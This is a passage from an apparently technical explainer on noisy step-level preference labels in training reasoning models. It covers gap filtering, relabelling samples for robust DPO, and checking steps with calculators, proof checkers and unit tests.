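A developer can require a minimum gap in success rates between the two candidates in a preference pair. In the earlier example, where the candidates succeed 90% and 85% of the time, requiring a gap of at least four successes in 16 rollouts lowers the share of reversed pairs from about 30% to about 12%. However, it keeps only 8% of the pairs. If the worse candidate succeeds 50% of the time, the same rule keeps 89%.

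The rule therefore mostly removes pairs from which a model could learn little about success. It also removes pairs from hard problems where every candidate step usually fails, even if one step is right and the other wrong. Running more rollouts recovers some of these pairs but takes more compute, and it doesn't help when rollouts from the wrong step succeed more often than rollouts from the right one.

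Other selective methods have improved the trained policy. Masking harmful steps in failed runs helped a software agent slightly, and labelling bad steps in solutions that reached the right answer lowered errors on MATH. Both methods changed which steps the model learned from, so their results don't isolate the effect of correcting a wrong label.

### Relabelling a sample

Experts can estimate the error rate that robust DPO needs by checking a random sample of pairs. If they check 400 pairs and find 20% reversed, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Experts in *Hard2Verify* needed 16 minutes per step for olympiad-style problems. At that rate, checking both steps in all 400 pairs would take over 200 hours. School-level steps should take far less time.

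A small error in the estimated share of reversed labels matters more when that share is higher. If the true share is 24% and the developer uses 20%, the loss behaves as if about 7% of the labels were still reversed. If the true share is 40% and the developer uses 36%, it behaves as if about 14% were.

Estimating error rates from separate samples of easy and hard problems would remove the bias in the earlier example, but the hard problems would still require many more pairs. At a 35% error rate, robust DPO needs about 11 times as many pairs as it would with clean labels for the same theoretical guarantee, compared with 1.2 times at 5%. No known experiment has estimated separate error rates for step pairs, used them to correct the loss, and measured the resulting policy.

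### Checking steps by computer

When a program can check a step, the label doesn't depend on a model's judgment or its ability to recover from an error. A calculator rejects "12 + 5 = 18" even if every rollout from that step reaches the correct answer, 3. But it accepts "20 − 12 = 8" because the arithmetic is right, even though the step leaves the price of the notebook out of Maya's change.

A proof checker is stricter because it accepts a step only if the step follows by formal rules from what came before. It would reject an unchecked condition or a general rule inferred from a few cases. But a person or a model must first translate the problem and its steps into a formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker may approve a valid proof of a different statement. Dropping everything that is hard to translate would also narrow the range of problems in the training data.

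Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, give weaker evidence about individual steps. Like a final-answer check, they check the combined result of many actions, so a run can pass despite a harmful edit. A sound first edit can also fail the tests until the agent makes a second edit.

In the maze experiments, checking every move worked better than checking only the end of a route. This is the most direct evidence that exact step checks improve a trained policy. The rules of a maze are simple enough that every move can be checked completely, but solutions written in ordinary language can rarely be checked this way.
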